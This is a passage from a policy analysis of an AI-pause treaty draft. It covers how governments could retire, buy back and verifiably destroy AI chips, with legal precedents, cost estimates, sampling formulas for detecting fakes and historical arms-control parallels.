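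The MIRI draft has inspectors certify the destruction of broken chips and forbids salvaging or reselling their parts without permission. But the stock of chips wouldn't shrink, because the draft allows factories to replace aging chips and even to expand the stock modestly for approved uses.

Refusing to replace chips would still help a good deal, even though it can't match the break-even rate. It would end the growth in computing power, which has recently been about as fast as the usual estimate of algorithmic progress. Unlike retiring declared chips, it would also shrink hidden stocks, because their owners could no longer replace chips that fail.

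### Restricting research instead

Governments could retire fewer chips if they slowed the rate at which algorithms improve. If restrictions halved the speed of progress, so that a threefold gain took two years, the break-even retirement rate would fall from 67% to 42% a year. To rely on chip failures alone, at 9% a year, governments would have to slow progress to about a twelfth of its unrestricted speed.

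The MIRI draft keeps the chips and relies on research restrictions, because AI could still improve through better algorithms if only computing were limited, or through more computing if only algorithms were. It would restrict research that improves general-purpose models, work on better AI chips, and work on training methods designed to avoid monitored facilities. The inspectorate would decide which of these projects to monitor and which to ban. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

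Governments would interview researchers and place American and Chinese auditors inside the riskiest organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Tracking the smaller groups seems possible, but according to the draft, a few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach unnoticed.

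Scher and colleagues themselves call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". The precedents they cite are mixed. Since 1946, American law has treated nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment it is created, but the Supreme Court has never settled whether this violates freedom of speech. The government came close to a test in 1979, when it tried to stop a magazine from publishing how the hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case. The United States also controlled encryption as a munition until 1996, but strong encryption software still spread around the world.

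Critics of research limits doubt that regulators could recognize the research they are supposed to stop. This is a serious problem if most progress comes from data. A company might publish a new training set that makes its chatbot more pleasant to use, and people would notice only later that the model had also become more capable. Regulators could ban all work on training data, but that would restrict a large part of ordinary software development.

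Some readers of Plan A would rather restrict the supply of chips heavily and let research continue. One of them guesses that this could gain 15 to 30 years. It would work only if scarce computing also greatly slowed research, because algorithmic progress of even 1.5-fold a year multiplies effective compute more than 400-fold over 15 years. Other critics think Plan A controls research too loosely. It relies partly on making companies publish their methods, so that they have less reason to race to find new ones. These critics want penalties for spreading the most dangerous discoveries.

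Whichever approach governments chose, they would need to know how fast methods were improving. The training runs that inspectors approve under the MIRI draft would give them a rough measure, though it would miss any method known only to a secret project. A treaty could tie retirement to that measure, so that governments retired no chips in a year without progress and half of them in a year when efficiency doubled.

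## Buying chips back from their owners

Most of the chips that governments would retire on such a schedule belong to private companies, which paid hundreds of billions of dollars for them. In most countries, a government that took the chips would owe the owners compensation. Payment might also persuade owners to hand over chips they would otherwise hide. But no government is known to have published a detailed proposal for a chip buyback, and the MIRI draft covers the subject in one short paragraph, with no prices or budget.

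### What the MIRI draft offers owners

Scher and colleagues describe two ways to compensate the owner of a working chip. A government can buy the chip and put it in a declared facility, or the owner can keep it but move it to a declared facility in return for an inducement such as subsidized electricity. Neither option reduces the number of chips, so a government that wanted fewer would have to buy chips and destroy them.

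Subsidizing electricity for chips is far cheaper than buying them. An H100-equivalent at a large site needs about a kilowatt, which would cost about $700 a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly what American industry pays. Buying an H100 at the draft's 2025 price would cost about $31,000. If 400,000 chips had to leave small sites, paying for their electricity at large ones would cost $280 million a year, while buying them all would cost $12.5 billion.

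The draft rates these payments as very useful for a government gathering clusters of 16 to 100 chips on its own territory, less reliable for clusters of 1,000, and of no use for the largest sites, which inspectors can find anyway. The payments are less useful to a suspicious rival, because a government running a secret project won't sell its chips for a subsidy.

Some of this could start before a treaty. Scher and Thiergart suggest tax incentives or help with infrastructure for universities and startups that move their chips into large data centers. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, would limit small buyers' direct purchases and steer them toward renting from cloud companies. Governments would have fewer scattered owners to find and pay later.

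Broken chips need a separate price. The draft would have governments buy them at a discount, but the discount can't be too large. Suppose a working H100 sells for $25,000, a repair costs $2,000, and half of all repairs succeed. A broken chip is then worth up to $10,500 to a repair shop, and a government offering $1,000 would get very few broken chips. The offer also has to stay below the price of a working chip, because otherwise owners would lose nothing by breaking working ones.

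### Taking chips by law

If owners refuse to sell, a government can take the chips. Scher and colleagues note that the United States could use the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which lets the government take private property for public use if it pays "just compensation". The Supreme Court confirmed in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, that this duty to pay applies to movable goods as well as land. Owners can sue for more money afterward, so a dispute over the price needn't delay the transfer.

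Courts normally award fair market value, meaning the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. This usually excludes the owner's expected profits, and customers who lose a service get nothing.

Market value is hard to define when the government's own policy affects prices. A ban on frontier training would make chips less valuable, but a halt in production would raise their value by making them scarcer. The closest precedent may be *United States v. Cors* (1949), about a tugboat that the government requisitioned during the Second World War. The Supreme Court ruled that the owner wasn't entitled to the part of the price that came from the government's urgent demand for tugs. By the same reasoning, chip owners probably wouldn't be entitled to any price increase caused by the buyback.

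A government could also ban possession of the chips and pay nothing. American regulators did this in 2018 with bump stocks, devices that make rifles fire faster, and federal courts rejected the owners' claims for compensation. The Supreme Court later struck down the ban for a reason unrelated to compensation. A similar ban on hardware worth hundreds of billions of dollars would face much stronger opposition in court, and it would give every small owner a reason not to report their chips.

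The Defense Production Act gives the president a separate power to buy critical technology for government use or resale. Its purpose is to build industrial capacity, so it would suit buying chips for a government data center better than buying them to scrap.

China's constitution and Civil Code also let the state take private property, including movable property, in the public interest, but require it to pay compensation. A Chinese company would probably be less able to contest the price. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires fair compensation too. American companies with chips in a country such as Malaysia would depend on local law and any applicable investment treaties.

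### What the chips would cost

The draft's 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s is about $31,250 per chip, or about $31 billion for a million chips. At that price, the roughly 40 million H100-equivalents now running would cost about $1.25 trillion.

This is probably too high, because newer chips provide the same computing for less money. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's revenue from computing hardware was about $264 billion from early 2022 to October 2025. If sales continued at that pace, the total reached about $290 billion by the end of the year. Other companies' chips can be much cheaper. Epoch AI's figures for Google's v6e TPU imply about $4,400 per H100-equivalent, though that is what Google pays its suppliers, not what the chips would sell for. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 therefore probably cost their buyers $300 billion to $400 billion, or $15,000 to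 $20,000 each.

The same range looks reasonable for 2026. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said in 2024 that Blackwell chips would cost $30,000 to $40,000. The Blackwell B200 does the work of about 2.25 H100s, so this comes to $13,000 to $18,000 per H100-equivalent. Buyers have had little room to bargain since then, because demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

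Depreciation lowers the bill less than one might expect because the chips are so new. If sales have been growing 2.5-fold a year, the average H100-equivalent is only about 1.1 years old. Writing chips off evenly over six years would reduce the total by 18%, and over three years by 34%. Which schedule to use is disputed. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* recalls that financial analysts criticized cloud companies for using six years because they assumed rental prices for older chips would collapse. Prices then recovered, and customers booked all the capacity due to open until August or September 2026.

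Used prices aren't enough to determine what the chips are worth. Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI* reports that used H100s sold for as much as $50,000 in mid-2024 before their prices dropped sharply, while new ones stayed at $25,000 to $40,000 into early 2026. An index from Barkr, a vendor in this market, rose 18% between July 2024 and March 2026. Laurent's *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026) cautions that the published figures are mostly asking prices. For one version of the A100, an older Nvidia chip, they range from $2,000 for a used card to $12,000 for a new one. Organized trading may provide better data, such as on the marketplace described in SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026), but no market this small could show what 40 million chips would sell for.

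Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that each new generation of chips lowers the price of old ones, and that a glut can make resale prices collapse. If governments stopped production, new chips would no longer push prices down, and a three-year-old H100 might hold its price for years. A government planning to buy chips and halt production should therefore set the price it will pay before it announces the halt.

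The table compares several ways of working out the bill.

| Basis for payment | Per H100-equivalent | 1 million | 40 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft's 2025 price | $31,250 | $31 billion | $1.25 trillion |
| Estimated average purchase price | $15,000–20,000 | $15–20 billion | $600–800 billion |
| The same, written down over six years | $12,300–16,400 | $12–16 billion | $490–660 billion |
| Whole site, including the building | $50,000 | $50 billion | $2 trillion |

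The last row uses Epoch AI's figure of $35 billion for an Amazon site with about 700,000 H100-equivalents. The site's cost is relevant because a company that sells its chips is left with a building full of cooling and power equipment that has little other use.

Buying every chip would cost about as much as the $700 billion Congress authorized to rescue the financial system in 2008. To offset a threefold yearly gain in algorithms, a government would have to buy about 27 million chips in the first year, for $400 billion to $530 billion. Buying only the roughly 400,000 chips at small sites would be much easier.

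### Lost services, loans and who pays

The purchase price doesn't include the value of the work the chips would have done. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists an H100 at $2.82 an hour, or about $24,700 for a year of continuous use. It lists a B200 at $3.68 an hour, or about $14,300 a year per H100-equivalent. At these rates, renting all 40 million H100-equivalents for a year would cost $570 billion to $990 billion, roughly as much as buying them.

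These figures measure the loss only roughly. They overstate it because part of the rent pays for electricity and staff, which a shutdown would save, and because rents would fall if companies tried to rent out the whole stock at once. They also understate it because customers often value a service at more than they pay for it. Barnett points out that losing inference would make a pause much more costly, which is a good reason to buy only the chips that governments can't monitor or that would make breakout too quick.

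Lenders also have a stake in these chips. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, raised loans of $2.3 billion in 2023 and $7.5 billion in 2024, secured largely on Nvidia chips. The biggest owners may need to borrow more too. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

Suppose a company still owes $70 million on a cluster and the government buys it for $60 million. The lender would take the full payment, and the company would still owe $10 million with no chips to earn it. A few such cases would be manageable, but an industry-wide buyback could bankrupt many cloud companies and pass the losses on to their lenders. Governments could avoid this by paying at least the outstanding debt, though the most reckless borrowers would then benefit most.

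Taxpayers wouldn't have to pay the full cost, because the owners who kept their chips would benefit from the scarcity and could contribute through a levy. If governments bought 20 million H100-equivalents for $300 billion to $400 billion, a levy on the other 20 million could cover the cost over ten years. Before interest, the levy would be $1,500 to $2,000 a year per H100-equivalent, or 10% to 14% of the B200 rent. AI services would cost more, but people who still had the use of the chips would pay much of the bill.

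Sharing the cost between countries would be harder. The United States has most of the chips, so it would have to pay its companies far more than China would. The US government might reasonably ask China to contribute, and China might object that the United States had created the problem.

### How owners would respond

An owner who expects the price to rise will wait. Each chip the government buys makes the rest scarcer, so waiting can be profitable even if the government never raises its offer. To discourage waiting, a government could announce a price that falls each month, followed by compulsory purchase. That should work on thousands of small owners, but less well on the five companies that hold about 71% of the world's AI computing, since each of them could spend years in court and knows that the program would fail without it.

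Owners will also hand in their worst chips. If a government offered $20,000 for any data center chip, owners would keep their B200s and turn in A100s, which have about a third of an H100's speed and sell refurbished for around $7,800. A billion dollars would then buy 50,000 chips with the computing power of only 16,000 H100s. Paying by measured speed would fix most of this, though owners would still start with the chips that use the most electricity, some of which they were about to scrap.

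A more serious problem is that a promise to buy chips makes them less financially risky to own. A company unsure whether to order another 10,000 would worry less if it expected the government to buy them back at cost. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile computing beforehand, and a buyback would let them sell any chips they decided not to hide. The obvious remedy is to pay only for chips sold before a cutoff date, preferably one that has passed when the program is announced. Manufacturers' sales records and serial numbers would show which chips qualify.

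Buying back smuggled chips would reward people who broke American law, but refusing to pay would leave one of the largest undeclared stocks in the world where it is. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, which would cost $10 billion to $13 billion at average purchase prices. The Chinese government could pay for them itself, and paying only for chips smuggled before a cutoff date would at least avoid rewarding new smuggling.

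### Uranium from Russian warheads

The United States has bought dangerous material from a rival before. In 1993 it agreed to buy 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian nuclear weapons, enough for about 20,000 warheads. Russian plants diluted the uranium until it was suitable only for power stations, while American monitors checked the process. A US company bought the diluted uranium and resold it to electricity producers. The last shipment arrived in December 2013.

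Russia delivered the full 500 tonnes and earned about $17 billion. For much of that time, the fuel supplied around a tenth of American electricity. Russia still had hundreds of tonnes of highly enriched uranium when the program ended, so the purchase reduced its capacity to make weapons but did not come close to eliminating it.

The program shows that two rivals can keep up a verified purchase for twenty years, even through serious quarrels over price. In 1998, Congress had to provide $325 million to keep the deal going after uranium prices fell. Paying in installments also helped, because Russia would have lost future income if it had stopped delivering. A chip buyback could copy this by paying a government each year for the chips that inspectors have seen destroyed.

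The finances would be very different, though. The American buyer could recover its money because diluted uranium was valuable as fuel and nearly useless for weapons. There is no way to alter a chip so that it still runs large models but can't help train one, and if the government destroys the chips, it has nothing to sell. Russia was also short of money in 1993 and had more uranium than it needed, while today's chip owners are trying to buy more chips. $17 billion would pay for only about a million H100-equivalents, or 2% of all those sold by the end of 2026.

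### Cash for Clunkers

The American car program of 2009 was much faster. Buyers received $3,500 or $4,500 toward a new car if they traded in an old one with poor fuel economy, and dealers had to destroy the old engine. Congress provided $1 billion, which nearly ran out within a week, then added $2 billion. In under two months, the program paid about $2.85 billion for some 678,000 cars, roughly 0.3% of the vehicles on American roads.

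Its rules dealt sensibly with two of the problems a chip buyback would face. The old car had to be in working order, which excluded wrecks, and the owner had to have registered and insured it for the previous year, which stopped people from buying one just to collect the money. A chip program could require a speed test and proof of a year's ownership. The rush in the first week also suggests that a generous fixed price can bring in thousands of small owners quickly.

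The lasting effect was small. Atif Mian and Amir Sufi estimated that the program led to about 370,000 extra car sales in July and August 2009, but that lower sales afterward had canceled out nearly all of them by March 2010. A later study by Mark Hoekstra, Steven Puller and Jeremy West found that about 60% of the subsidies went to households that would have bought a car during those two months anyway. A government buying old chips should expect to waste money in the same way.

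Cash for Clunkers was meant to help carmakers through a recession, not to reduce the number of cars, and everyone who took part left with a new vehicle. Under a similar program for chips, a company that replaced an A100 with a B200 would have about seven times the computing power. Even if a chip buyback paid cash with no conditions, owners could spend it on newer hardware unless the government had already closed that market.

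### Fishing boats

Governments have often bought fishing boats to protect fish stocks. This is probably the closest parallel to buying back chips, because the aim is to reduce capacity while the industry keeps working. In the mid-1990s, the US government spent about $25 million on 79 boats that fished for cod and similar species off New England, removing around a fifth of the fleet's capacity. In a 2000 report, Congress's auditors found that 62 previously inactive boats, whose owners had held unused permits, had since begun catching those fish.

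Unused chips could also undermine a buyback. About 10 million of the H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2026 will probably not be running yet. If a government buys only working chips, owners can replace them with the unused ones in warehouses.

Buybacks can also make the problem worse before they begin. In a 2005 economic model by Colin Clark, Gordon Munro and Rashid Sumaila, fishermen who expect a buyback invest in more boats than they otherwise would. Better equipment then erodes whatever reduction the buyback achieves. Maria Palomares and Daniel Pauly estimated in 2019 that better technology raises the catching power of fishing boats by about 2% to 4% a year. At that rate, it would offset a 20% cut in capacity in six to eleven years. With algorithms improving threefold a year, a 20% cut in AI chips would be offset in less than eleven weeks.

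Some fishing programs did better. In 2003, a buyback on the US Pacific coast retired 91 trawlers for $46 million in an auction where owners named their price. The government compared each bid with the value of the boat's past catches, so it didn't pay high prices for boats that caught little. The remaining fishermen agreed to repay most of the cost from later earnings. An auction for small clusters could work the same way, with owners bidding a price per H100-equivalent.

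In 1998, Congress paid $90 million to remove nine factory ships from the Alaskan pollock fishery. Most of the money was a loan that the rest of the industry had to repay. The same law named the ships that could continue fishing and kept others out, so nobody could replace the ones that had left. Governments could prevent replacements more easily with chips than with boats, because a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced chips, whereas almost any coastal country can build a trawler. They would need controls on replacements in place before the first payment.

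## Destroying chips so that others can verify it

A government that buys chips to scrap them must also convince its rivals that it has destroyed them. Film of a shredder is weak evidence, because the operators could feed it dead chips, older models or empty casings and send the good chips to a hidden data center. The rivals would then record working chips as destroyed in the inventory and be worse informed than before.

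### Why a broken chip still counts

Under the MIRI draft, broken, surplus and retired chips "continue to be treated as functional chips" until the inspectorate certifies their destruction. If one of a company's H100s burns out, the company must still keep it in a declared facility, list it in the register and get approval to move it. The company also may not destroy the chip without oversight, because inspectors can't distinguish a chip that its owner shredded in private from one that its owner secretly sold.

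*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early design for monitoring AI chips, proposes a more lenient rule. Owners would report damaged chips to a central directory, and inspectors would investigate only if one owner lost a large number or destroyed them beyond recognition.

The lenient version needs a reliable failure rate, so that inspectors can tell when a country reports too many failures. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, 40 million chips would produce 180,000 broken ones a year. Meta's experience suggested an upper limit of about 9%, or 3.6 million. With a range this wide, a country could invent a million failures a year without looking suspicious, so the stricter rule seems justified.

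The MIRI draft also bans salvaging or reselling parts unless the inspectorate allows it. Repair shops can use parts from several dead boards to fix another one, so a trade in scrap would also supply working chips. The draft leaves the approved methods of destruction to an annex that MIRI hasn't written.

### From the rack to the shredder

Inspectors would first compare a list of the chips' serial numbers with the register. According to Shavit, manufacturers often burn the number into the chip, so inspectors can read it electronically and check that it matches the label. They would then test a random sample to see whether the chips are genuine. They should choose the sample only after the owner has handed over the whole batch, or the owner could supply genuine chips for the sample and fakes for the rest.

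Inspectors can work at the data center or at a neutral site. Shavit expects that security-conscious owners would prefer a neutral site, since they can easily remove the servers and take out the storage drives first. The chips would then be most vulnerable to tampering in transit. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) suggests video surveillance in storage and in transit to detect tampering. Testing and shredding the chips in the same building on the same day would also help.

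Afterward, inspectors from both sides would sign a certificate listing the chips' serial numbers and the method, place and date of destruction, and delete those numbers from the register. If anyone later found a working chip with one of those numbers, that alone would be strong evidence of cheating.

### What to destroy, and how

An H100's processor die is 814 square millimeters of silicon. It shares a package with the stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it. The package sits on a board with power circuits and connectors. Eight of these boards plug into a larger one, which has switch chips to link them.

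The die is the most important part to destroy because very few factories can make another. The memory comes next because only three companies make it (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*), so a secret program that could produce processors might still want old memory stacks. The boards and switch chips are useful for repairing hidden servers and linking them together. Ordinary racks, pumps and power supplies are easy to buy elsewhere, so the inspectorate could reasonably let owners keep them.

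Shredding, grinding or melting a chip is irreversible. Cutting off connectors or wiping the chip's built-in software leaves the die intact, and a good workshop could probably undo the damage. The strong magnets used to ruin hard disks do nothing to a processor. A high voltage can burn out circuits, but inspectors can't see how many have survived. Partial damage might leave most of a chip usable. Nvidia sells the H100 with 12 of the design's 144 compute units switched off, which lets it use dies with a few defects.

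Existing disposal standards were written for other purposes, such as protecting data. NIST's Special Publication 800-88, the main American guide to erasing data, lists shredding, pulverizing, melting and incineration as ways to destroy storage devices, and includes a sample certificate that records the serial number and method. The National Security Agency requires solid-state storage that held classified data to be reduced to particles no larger than about 2 millimeters across. Meeting that requirement would break an H100's die into about 200 fragments. Far less damage would stop the chip from working, but fragments this small would also prevent anyone from passing off a nearly whole die as scrap.

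Recycling standards such as R2, which many American recyclers follow, conflict with the MIRI draft because they favor reuse over destruction. European rules require recyclers to remove larger circuit boards and treat them separately. Since 2025, the Basel Convention has required the receiving country's consent before anyone exports electronic waste to it, which could delay a plan to destroy chips in a neutral country. Shredding the chips needn't prevent metal recovery, since a smelter can extract the gold and copper afterward.

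### Dummies and swapped labels

Smugglers have already tried to fool inspectors with fake servers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges against three men in March 2026 over the Supermicro servers. According to Fortune (2026), they allegedly filled a Southeast Asian customer's warehouse with thousands of dummy servers after sending the real ones to China. Prosecutors say cameras filmed two people using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them to the dummies, which later passed as real in a Commerce Department audit. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

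One of the three, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (AsiaOne, 2026). *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Supermicro's co-founder denies the charges.

The dummies didn't work, so switching them on would have exposed them. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check whether equipment runs and look for damaged labels. They would use serial numbers for a first screening, then have a powered-on chip prove its identity with its secret key. Inspectors could also time the chip as it multiplies large tables of random numbers. An A100 labeled as an H100 would take about three times as long as a real H100.

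Broken chips are harder to check because many of them can't switch on. Suppose an owner has 1,000 working H100s and buys 1,000 dead, unregistered ones from before the treaty. The owner moves the labels from the working chips to the dead ones, hands in the dead chips and keeps the working ones. X-rays wouldn't reveal the swap, because the dead chips are genuine H100s.

Inspectors could make it much harder to substitute a dead chip for a registered one by recording features that nobody can transfer between chips. When they first register a chip, they could photograph the tiny scratches and irregularities on its package under a microscope. American engineers developed a similar tag for missiles around 1990, using a random pattern of reflective particles set in clear plastic. Governments could also buy up old dead chips before the search for working ones begins. The MIRI draft proposes discounted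 payments for broken chips, which would then remove a cheater's supply of substitutes as well as prevent repairs.

### How many chips to test

Testing every chip would be slow and take far more work than testing a random sample. Shavit guesses that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, so checking a million chips in a year would take up to 1,000 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had about 280 inspectors in 2021.

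If a fraction f of a large batch is fake, the chance that one random chip is genuine is 1 − f, and the chance that n random chips are all genuine is (1 − f)ⁿ. To find at least one fake with confidence c, inspectors need

n ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − f).

For 1% fakes and 95% confidence, this is ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1, so they have to test 299 chips. Shavit uses a formula of the same form to calculate how many chips inspectors must examine to catch one that took part in a banned training run. The table applies the formula to a batch of a million chips.

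| Share of fakes | Chips kept back | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The 1% standard is too loose for a batch this big. One percent of the batch is about 10,000 H100s, which Scher and colleagues calculate would reach their treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 1.2 days. A cheater who kept 1,000 chips would have a 74% chance of passing 299 tests. Inspectors could use a 0.1% standard instead, and three of them could do the necessary 2,995 tests in a year.

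Sampling saves much less work in small batches. If one chip in a batch of 100 is fake, inspectors have to test 95 chips to have a 95% chance of finding it, so they might as well test them all. The formula also assumes that the test always detects a fake. If it misses half of them, inspectors need 598 tests instead of 299.

### What the tests could reveal

Testing chips sold on the open market reveals few design secrets, because anybody with $40,000 can already buy an H100 and examine it under a microscope, and Nvidia's competitors presumably have. Chips that companies or governments design for their own use are more sensitive. A full diagnostic test might reveal how the circuits are arranged, how fast the memory responds or which parts often fail.

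Serial numbers can also reveal how much a manufacturer produces. In the Second World War, Allied statisticians used the numbers on captured German tanks to estimate how many Germany was building, and their estimates were much more accurate than those from spies. A long list of serial numbers from Huawei chips might similarly reveal the company's output. Inspectors need that figure for the inventory anyway, but China might not want it to become public.

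A test device could limit the leaks by showing only "pass" or "fail". Both sides would then have to trust the device. The owner would worry that it secretly recorded more than the result, and the inspectors would worry that the owner had rigged it to pass fakes. Arms control experts have worked on this problem for decades because it is much worse for nuclear warheads.

### Missiles without their warheads

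The INF Treaty of 1987 is the best precedent for supervised destruction. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers within three years. They had eliminated 2,692 missiles by the 1991 deadline, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American.

Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each declared their missiles and named the sites where they would eliminate them. Inspectors from the other side checked the type and number of missiles, watched them being eliminated and confirmed the result in writing. The Soviets blew up most of their SS-20 missiles and disposed of 72 by launching them. The Americans burned the motors of their Pershing missiles and sawed cruise missiles in half lengthwise. Scher and colleagues note that inspectors could also monitor former missile factories for 13 years,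 weighing and sometimes X-raying vehicles that left.

The treaty worked well for the missiles it covered. Baker counts its inspection system among the strongest in nuclear arms control and finds no known major failure in any of those systems. But the treaty covered only declared missiles. The Soviet Union had given dozens of SS-23s to its allies before the treaty, and the United States learned of them only in 1990.

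The treaty also let each side remove the nuclear device and guidance system from a missile before handing it over, and the United States later put warheads from its Pershing missiles into bombs. This was acceptable because the treaty covered missiles, not warheads. An equivalent rule for chips would defeat the purpose, because owners could keep the processor and shred only the server around it.

Leaving out the warheads also avoided a problem that nobody has fully solved. To confirm that an object is a real warhead, inspectors would have to measure its radiation or look inside, and either could reveal how to build one. In 1967, the US government had inspectors watch the dismantling of a mixture of real and fake weapons. The inspectors got better at spotting the fakes when they had more access, but they also saw more classified information.

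From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed devices to measure a warhead's plutonium behind a barrier and show only a red or green light. They never put the devices into use.

In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that wouldn't collect the secret. Inspectors would send neutrons through the object onto detectors that the owner had loaded in advance with the reverse of a real warhead's pattern. A real warhead would cancel that pattern and leave a uniform reading, while a fake would leave visible differences. The inspectors would choose at random which detectors to use on which object, so the owner couldn't load them to suit a fake. Researchers have tested the idea on harmless objects. Inspectors would still need at least one warhead they knew was real for comparison.

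This last difficulty hardly exists for commercial chips, because each side can buy its own reference copies. It could be serious for a secret military chip, which may not be available outside the program that made it. Inspectors could then skip the test and watch the owner destroy the chip's entire server, but they would have to rely on production records to show that it contained the right chips.

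### Chemical weapons and battleships

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers a much larger stock: its members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The convention defines destruction as an essentially irreversible process and bans dumping in water, burial and open-pit burning. Inspectors stayed at the destruction plants while the plants were running and could take samples to check the contents. Scher and colleagues report that members also declared 97 production facilities, and that inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them.

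The work took far longer than planned. Members were supposed to finish within ten years, with a possible extension to 2012, but Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023. Much of the delay came from the danger of handling nerve gas and local opposition to incinerators, which would be much smaller problems for chips. Undeclared chips could still cause trouble, as undeclared weapons did in Syria. Foreign governments helped destroy the 1,300 tonnes that Syria declared, but international investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017.

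Scrapping warships was much easier to verify than destroying chips. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty limited the fleets of five powers and, as Scher and colleagues point out, listed the ships to scrap by name. The owners had six months to make most of these unfit for combat, by removing guns and other essential equipment, and 18 months to finish scrapping them. They could sink a ship, break it up or convert it into a target. The treaty provided for no inspectors, but there was little need for them because a battleship was longer than a city block and took years to build.

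The treaty also let the United States and Japan turn two unfinished hulls each into aircraft carriers. Japan's two, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Any exception for reusing AI hardware could go wrong similarly if a part that seems harmless today became important for a later way of building AI.

### Destruction, storage or disablement

Destroying chips costs little beyond the value of the chips themselves. If an inspector costs $300,000 a year and tests 1,000 chips in that time, testing every chip adds $300 per chip, or at most 2% of the $15,000 to $20,000 that buyers probably paid for each. Testing only a sample would cost far less. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so a million H100s in these servers would weigh about 16,000 tonnes, less than 0.03% of the 62 million tonnes of electronics that the world discarded in 2022. Ten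 shredders that each handled two tonnes an hour could destroy them in about five weeks of continuous running.

The table compares destruction with three ways of putting chips out of use while keeping them.

| Method | Main cost | Time to carry out | Time to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shredding | The chips themselves | Weeks to months per million | As long as it takes to make new chips |
| Sealed storage | Warehouses, guards and lost use | Weeks to months | Weeks to months |
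| Removing essential parts | Labor, separate storage and lost use | Weeks to months | Until the owner gets the parts back or replaces them |
| Remote disablement | Developing a secure mechanism | Minutes, once it exists | Minutes, unless the change is permanent |

Owners would find storing chips easier to accept than destroying them, and Iran accepted storage for its centrifuges, but somebody would have to monitor the chips for as long as the pause lasts. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras in place worldwide, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote. At about 160 H100-equivalents per rack, the current stock of chips would fill 250,000 racks, so sealing every rack would take more than ten times as many seals as the agency has in place. Locking whole warehouses would require fewer seals, but inspectors would have to check that nobody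 had swapped the contents.

Inspectors could check for dummy chips with a method that Avellar and Grunewald discuss for export controls. The inspector picks a serial number at random, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby embassy or similar office. Dummies would soon fail this test, but it wouldn't stop a government that had decided to break the seals openly.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider complete shutdown a reliable last resort because an operator can cut the power to a whole data center from a single point. But a host government that took over the building could turn the power back on just as easily.

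Remote disablement is the fastest option, but current chips lack the necessary security. The MIRI draft would let the inspectorate require it. A permanent version could burn out tiny fuses in the chip. Inspectors would still want to test a sample of chips afterward, because the owner might have blocked the command. Scher and Thiergart also list partial disablement, in which new firmware, better chip security and operating licenses would restrict existing chips to inference. This would preserve most of the chips' value, but nobody has shown that it would work against a government that has the chips.

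The methods can work in sequence, much as navies disarmed ships and then scrapped them under the naval treaty. Owners could quickly remove the boards that link the chips and send those boards to another country, then hand over the chips for testing and shredding during the following year. A government that changed its mind before the chips were destroyed would have to find new boards to link them again.

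The MIRI draft requires destruction only as one of two options for a country that leaves the agreement. The country must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, either move its covered clusters abroad into approved custody or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond anything they readily found in past treaties. A country leaving to build superintelligence would probably refuse, and it could finish a large training run well before the notice period ended.

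Countries that stay in the agreement would have to agree on who destroys chips first. The Chemical Weapons Convention set common deadlines of 1% of each country's stock after three years, 20% after five, 45% after seven and all of it after ten. The United States and China could destroy chips one small batch at a time and wait for each other's certificates. Destroying equal numbers wouldn't work for long, because China has perhaps 4 million H100-equivalents and would run out while the United States still had about 25 million. Destroying equal percentages would avoid this, but the United States would keep its sevenfold lead, and China might demand deeper American cuts before it destroyed any chips.

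## Releasing computing power when a pause ends

Most proposals for a pause expect it to end, and training would then resume on whatever chips were left. A planned ending would be safer than a breakout in one respect, because every government would know the date and nobody would get a head start by cheating. But all the owners would start again at about the same time, with better methods than they had when they stopped.

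### Effective compute after five years

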